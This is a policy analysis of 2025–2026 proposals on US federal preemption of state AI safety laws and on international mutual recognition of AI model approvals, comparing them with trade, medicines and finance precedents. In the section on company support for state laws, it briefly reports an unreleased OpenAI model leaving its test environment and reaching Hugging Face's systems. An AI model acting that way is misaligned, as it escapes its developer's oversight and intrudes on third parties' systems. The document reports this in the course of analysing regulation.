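On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the subjects on which states could no longer legislate: public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

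In place of the state rules, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. They would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Some of Europe's notified bodies competed in much the same way when certifying medical devices.

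To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

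Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. The numbers match, but California uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government may stop a model. A court couldn't use this procedure to block a model that threatened to kill 40 people, because that is below the threshold. Cimino added that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls, like the one it used against Anthropic's models in June.

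Hashim reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such power, so California would lose only the option of adding one later. The draft might also stop other states from adopting a power they are already considering. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general proposed letting the state suspend AI companies, according to The Next Web.

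The draft was also hard to update because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment.

Anthropic promised changes within days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said that Congress should override state safety law only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Cimino said the next version would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. The draft already preserved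 state whistleblower laws and the right to sue under ordinary liability law. Mowshowitz preferred Cimino's reply to a full defence of the draft's preemption wording, but still found it unacceptable because the draft was not the very strong federal standard Cimino described.

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

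| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | California's frontier rules, for developers that sign | The EU code or a federal agreement |
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing |
| SB 53's own clause | California's incident reporting, for developers that opt in | A federal rule about as strict, or stricter |
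| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Federal reports and audits, and a CAISI test that can't block release |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and similar laws | Checks by evaluators who must meet federal standards |
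| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The same laws, and state suspensions over catastrophic risk | Self-certified evaluators and court orders |

### Company support for stricter state laws

OpenAI has asked a state for stricter AI regulation, which is evidence that companies don't only want to block it. On 22 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier. Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity rules and monitoring of models during training, after one of its unreleased models had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

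OpenAI endorsed four more California bills the following month. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledges that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them and changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. One bill would establish a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and another would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. These two bills might help build the supply of assessors that Khan found missing from the federal plan. The other two concern children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane also wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

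The Next Web is more sceptical. It argues that OpenAI already does everything it wants Congress to require, so the rules would burden smaller competitors more, and notes that OpenAI hadn't commented on Florida's much harsher proposal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Although the money is his own and not the company's, his funding makes OpenAI's support for state laws look more selective.

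A company's support for a rule that barely burdens it is weak evidence of good faith. But some of OpenAI's requests would burden it. For example, it wants developers to be required to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into, and OpenAI had just had an accident of this kind.

The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI objects to differing state rules more than to strict ones. It supports state laws until Congress acts, and then wants federal law to displace them. A federal minimum that California could exceed would also have created a national standard. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't propose this for frontier safety, and that omission supports the charge that the company is trying to block regulation better than anything in its 2025 letter. Policy analysts cited by Broadband Breakfast warned in April 2026 that federal preemption could create a ceiling instead of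 a baseline.

### From American states to countries

No world legislature can override a French AI law the way Congress can override a Californian one. A strict French law stays in force until French lawmakers change it or the EU, to which France has given some of its powers, overrides it. Trade agreements and threats to withhold models can make such a law harder to keep, but they can't repeal it.

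Deemed compliance could spread between countries much more easily than preemption because it needs no higher government. Any legislature can write such a clause into its own law without a treaty. OpenAI's letter already asked an American state to accept a European code, and a company could make the same request in Canada or Kenya. Either country could respond as California did, by comparing the duties before accepting the foreign rule, treating a breach of that rule as a breach of its own law, and revoking acceptance if the rule weakened.

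Enforcement would be harder across a border. If a developer failed to report an accident under the EU code, Kenya would have to prove the failure, probably with documents held in Brussels or San Francisco. The EU's AI Office would have no automatic duty to hand them over.

Californians also elect members of Congress, so they have some say over a federal rule that replaces their own, whereas Kenyans have no vote on European rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in July 2026 partly for the sake of European companies. A country that had accepted those duties in place of its own would have had its protection postponed too.

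Khan's warning about timing applies to countries too. If Canada stopped testing models because the United States had promised to build a better test, it could end up with neither its own tests nor the American one. But Canada could start testing again whenever it chose, whereas California would need permission from Congress. This assumes that no treaty prevented Canada from doing so, that it had kept its testers, and that developers still gave it access.

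## Which terms keep recognition from lowering or blocking protection?

Recognition is least likely to weaken protection if the agreement sets a specific minimum, lets each country demand more, and lets an importing country ban a dangerous model immediately and keep the ban until the danger is gone. The importing country also needs to see enough of the evidence to know when to act. Each of these terms reduces the savings from recognition, and a government could misuse any of them to shelter its own companies.

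### The minimum and the right to exceed it

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements that would let an AI system certified in one region operate in another if it met a shared safety baseline. Negotiators would find that baseline hard to define. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments name the kinds of test they want but rarely state what result counts as a pass. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do appeared only twice in the sample.

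If an agreement only requires developers to test for cyber abilities, a developer can run one easy test and comply. A pass mark is harder to evade, but it keeps out developers that miss it and small ones that can't afford the test. A government could also push for a mark that its own companies' models meet and a foreign rival's model narrowly misses. Negotiators can reduce this risk by agreeing on the mark before anyone knows how the newest models score.

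A recognition agreement should state that each country may exceed the minimum standard, because recognition can otherwise remove that right. The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU, published as *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, preserves each side's authority to choose its own level of protection. The Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand removes much of that authority and gives sellers a defence in court if goods from the other country break local rules for sale. *Information for New Zealand Policy Advisors*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), warns officials that the bar for new exemptions is "high".

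According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Users' Guide to the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2006), a new permanent exemption needs the consent of all ten governments in the arrangement, including those of the Australian states and territories. Australia got one for its plain tobacco packaging law. Without it, Australian shops could have sold branded packs that were legal in New Zealand. The New Zealand Gazette's *Regulatory Notices* (2013) show that the law had only a temporary exemption from October 2012 until the permanent one replaced it. New Zealand was planning a similar law, which probably made its consent easier to get.

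The guide lists "greater discipline on regulators contemplating the introduction of new standards" among the benefits of recognition. That discipline can prevent pointless rules, but it also discourages useful ones.

Letting countries exceed the minimum needn't cost developers much. In the earlier example, a developer paid €200,000 for assessments in five countries without recognition, and €40,000 if all five accepted one another's rules. If two of the five each required an extra €10,000 check, the total would be €60,000, and the developer would keep seven-eighths of the saving. It would save less if the stricter rules made it redesign the model or delay its release.

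A government could add a requirement and let only its own assessors check it. The 1998 agreement discourages this by letting the other side suspend its obligations if its products lose market access as a result. Each government must also normally give 60 days' notice of relevant rule changes, or less if safety requires faster action.

### Judging foreign testers

An importing country judges equivalence by outcome when it checks whether foreign testers catch about as many dangerous models as its own do, even if their methods differ. The 1998 agreement's medicines annex, *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, takes a similar approach to factory inspections. It requires the two systems to be comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory meets the rules, but doesn't require identical procedures.

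Two AI safety institutes could both test 20 models that researchers had deliberately given a dangerous ability. Suppose the importing country's institute catches 18 and the foreign one catches 14. Even if the institutes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 24% of the time. To tell whether the foreign institute is worse, they would need to test more models or find out why it missed six.

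Developers keep paying for two sets of tests while the importing country checks the exporting country's testers, and a protectionist government can prolong the checks for years. A deadline helps only if the agreement settles what happens when it passes. If silence counts as acceptance, the importing country may have to rely on testers it never finished checking, but if silence counts as refusal, a protectionist government can block recognition by not responding. Negotiators could instead require the importing country to publish its reasons for a refusal, so that the exporting country could fix the fault or dispute it. *Sec. 26.16 Suspension* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, already requires a side that contests a drug regulator's equivalence to do so in writing, in an "objective and reasoned manner".

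The importing country also needs to see confidential evidence, because a public verdict can hide weaknesses, as METR found at Anthropic. The 1998 agreement requires both sides to keep the trade secrets they exchange from the public. An AI agreement could let foreign testers read the logs in a secure room without taking copies. Some developers might stay out of a country that demanded this access, and officials might pass what they learned to a local competitor. Letting testers see only the records behind a particular test reduces both risks, but stops them from following unexpected leads.

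An agreement can also provide for inspections of the foreign assessors. Under the 1998 agreement, each government supervises its own assessors, and joint audits need the consent of both. If one government refuses an audit, the other can still challenge the assessor in writing and, if they disagree after 20 days, have the assessor suspended. Faveri and colleagues think the international accreditation networks could support recognition for AI, but would first have to extend their work to it.

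Audits take up the time of specialists who could be testing models, and a hostile government could order repeated audits to wear down a successful foreign assessor. A limit on routine audits would prevent this, but it should still allow extra audits when there is evidence of a problem.

### Bans, suspensions and expiry dates

A safeguard clause lets the importing country act before a dispute is settled. Under the 1998 agreement, a regulator can immediately ban or recall a product it finds may endanger health or safety, and has 15 days to tell the other side why. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, ministers need a two-thirds majority to settle the matter before a 12-month exemption runs out, and can extend the exemption by up to a year to put their decision into law.

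A safeguard also has to cover indirect imports. In 2004 New South Wales restricted petrol that evaporates easily in summer, because it worsens Sydney's air. The Commonwealth of Australia explains that the state had to exempt its rule from both the Trans-Tasman arrangement and the separate one among Australian states, because otherwise petrol that broke the rule could still have arrived from another state. For the same reason, the 1998 agreement doesn't oblige the United States to accept certificates from a third country that the EU recognises.

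Exporters can't fully rely on an approval that another government may suddenly override. A government could ban a foreign model in the week a domestic rival launches, and even if the ban lasted only three months, the foreign model might be out of date by the time it ended. Governments would find this harder if they had to publish their evidence and ban domestic models with the same fault.

Suspending an assessor affects every developer that uses it. Under the 1998 agreement, certificates the assessor has issued remain valid unless a regulator decides otherwise, for example for safety reasons. An AI agreement would need the same exception, because an assessor with a faulty test may already have approved several dangerous models. A suspension lasts until both governments agree on the assessor's future, which gives the challenger a lot of power. An AI agreement could end the suspension after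 six months unless a joint audit had confirmed the fault.

AI certificates need to expire as well, since developers change their models and tests stop working. If every update ended the certificate, a developer that updated its model monthly and needed six weeks for each assessment would never have a valid one. The developer could instead repeat a short set of tests after each update, and the full assessment only if those results changed. An importing country might also declare a test obsolete just after foreign models had passed it. The two governments could prevent this by retiring tests jointly on a published schedule. Either could still add a temporary test if it found a new danger.

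### One dangerous model under two clauses

A clause that blocks protection might read:

> Each country shall admit any AI model that the other has approved, and shall impose no further safety requirement on it. If the importing country finds that the model poses a serious threat to public safety, it may ban the model for up to 12 months. The ban then ends unless both countries agree to continue it.

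A clause that protects might read:

> Each country shall accept the other's test results for any AI model that meets the shared minimum. Either country may set stricter requirements that apply to foreign and domestic models alike. An importing country with evidence of serious danger may ban the model at once, but shall give its reasons within 15 days. The exporting country shall then let the importing country's testers examine the original test records. The ban lasts until the danger is gone, unless an independent panel finds the ban unjustified. Acceptance ends if the developer changes the model in a way that could affect the results.

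Suppose country A approves a chatbot and the developer starts selling it in country B. B's institute asks 40 people with basic computer skills to break into a simulated hospital network. Of the 20 allowed to use the chatbot, 12 succeed, compared with 1 of the 20 working without it. A's testers missed the danger because they asked the chatbot only single questions, while B's volunteers worked with it all day.

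| | Blocking clause | Protective clause |
|---|---|---|
| First day | B may ban the chatbot | B may ban the chatbot |
| After a month | The ban continues, but B has no right to A's records and can't require its all-day test for other models | B has explained the ban, may examine A's records and may require the all-day test for every model |
| After a dispute that A refuses to settle | The ban ends after 12 months, even if the chatbot hasn't changed | The ban continues until the developer fixes the chatbot, unless the panel finds it unjustified |

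The two clauses give B the same power on the first day, but by the end of the month A may have approved the developer's next model using the same single questions. Under the blocking clause, B would then have to admit that model, find the danger again and start another ban.

A might argue that the chatbot adds little because rival models give the same help. The panel should accept that argument and find the ban unjustified if B had left a domestic model with similar results on sale. If B had banned its own model too, the same help from rivals would mean only that several models were dangerous.

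Even if B banned the chatbot permanently, someone in A could still use it to attack a hospital in B. To prevent that, B needs A to restrict the model at home, so the minimum has to apply to each country's domestic market as well as its exports.

### How finance enforces shared minimums

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, sends experts from other countries to examine each member's laws and how well they work in practice, a process called *mutual evaluation*. FATF can't fine a government or a bank, but it publishes the ratings and puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list", with a plan for fixing them. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and FATF calls on governments to make their banks check transactions with those countries more closely or, in extreme cases, to restrict those transactions. Governments may set stricter rules than FATF's.

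Grey-listing seems to reduce the capital flowing into a country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, though some listed countries may have been losing investors anyway. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but it found that countries had much less success putting them into practice.

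Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the practice by posing as customers. They emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for companies whose owners would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, perhaps because the havens had faced more pressure.

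Powerful countries can also ignore FATF more easily. In 2016 its reviewers found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying companies' owners. Congress responded with a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the US rating in 2024, but a year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list.

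The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum levels of capital that banks should hold against losses. Its standards aren't legally binding, and countries may exceed them. Experts from other members compare each country's rules with the standards and publish a grade. The Committee has no blacklist, so the main penalty for a poor grade is embarrassment. In 2014 the experts rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because of an exemption for some derivatives trades, but the EU kept the exemption.

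Members can also delay adopting an agreed minimum. In 2025 the European Commission postponed new Basel rules on trading risks until January 2027, because other major financial centres hadn't adopted them and it didn't want to put European banks at a disadvantage. So the agreed minimum didn't stop competition from weakening protection, at least for a time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that peer review like FATF's could help countries align their AI rules without a treaty, such as those on how cloud companies check customers' identities. But FATF depends on banks, which handle most large payments and can refuse them. A developer that owns its data centre doesn't need a cloud company, so no outside business can refuse it service.

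A stronger penalty would be to cut off access to AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the possibility that future rules will limit powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance, and recommends helping countries meet the standards. Without that help, an AI grey list might mainly punish countries too poor to comply.

### What the United States and China could check

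Peer review works best between governments that will let foreign experts in. The United States and China are starting with much less. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A week later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Such a channel depends on governments choosing to report accidents, so they can still hide them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

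Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two countries could check each other's promises. A broad goal such as "we keep our AI safe" first has to become a claim that someone can check, such as "this version of the model passed these tests before release." The study discusses three ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These vary in maturity, and the researchers think it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

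Other proposals show what each approach might involve:

| Approach | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies | They would see trade secrets |
| Proof | Cryptography shows which model ran, without revealing its weights | The proof covers only the claim it was built for |
| Infrastructure | Governments monitor large data centres | A country may hide a small one |

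AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* supports giving inspectors broad physical access and letting them read companies' internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but two rival governments would have to let each other's officials into their most valuable companies.

Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points to tamper-evident records and to cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that verification technologies could let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. But a proof that a model passed a test doesn't show that the test was good. If the United States kept the questions secret, China would have to judge the test without seeing them, so recognising the approval would be much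 riskier than checking that the model passed.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could use existing hardware to verify some agreements covering data centres, though verifying others would need major investment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence from only one analysis that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, and what would happen after a violation.

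Recognition would also take more trust than the two governments have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their competition over chips, commercial AI and military uses leaves any talks on AI safety vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. For now, agreeing on a few minimum promises and ways to check them would be more realistic than accepting each other's approvals.

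### Countries that can't test frontier models

Kenya can't match the testing that Britain or the United States does, so in practice it may have to choose between relying on foreign approval and requiring none. Suppose developers offer two dangerous models there. With no tests, both go on sale. If Kenya requires approval from a foreign institute that catches 80% of dangerous models, an average of 0.4 will get through. Even imperfect foreign approval is much better than nothing, if the institute tests for dangers that matter in Kenya.

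Kenya can accept foreign approvals of AI models without a mutual agreement and stop whenever it likes, whereas a treaty might oblige it to keep admitting models. It has few approvals of its own for other countries to recognise, so it would gain little from a mutual agreement. It could require approvals from two institutes that use different methods, and add a small test of its own in Kiswahili, because a model's safeguards may work less well in that language. It could also make its acceptance of a model lapse automatically if any country that had approved the model restricted it.

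Waiting for two approvals would delay some useful products, and the Kiswahili test could be used to favour local developers. If Kenya published the test questions after each round, such favouritism would be harder to hide, but it would need new questions for the next round.

There is a precedent in medicine. The World Health Organization assesses important medicines and, with the manufacturer's consent, shares its confidential reports with national regulators. Participating regulators aim to decide on a medicine within 90 days and can still reject it. A regulator with a small staff can therefore use an expert assessment without repeating it. An AI version would need an assessor that many countries trusted and developers willing to let it share their evidence.

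Smaller jurisdictions can also build on the regulators they already have. Dubai's financial centre certifies AI through its data protection commissioner, who already had the power to accredit certifiers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Starting this way costs much less than founding an AI safety institute, though a data protection office's staff may know little about cyberattacks or bioweapons.

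In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask the United Nations to develop a common safety baseline from existing frameworks. They also want a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in the talks, and trials in which a few countries jointly test AI products across borders. Such trials could give Kenyan officials testing experience before they have to decide which foreign approvals to trust.
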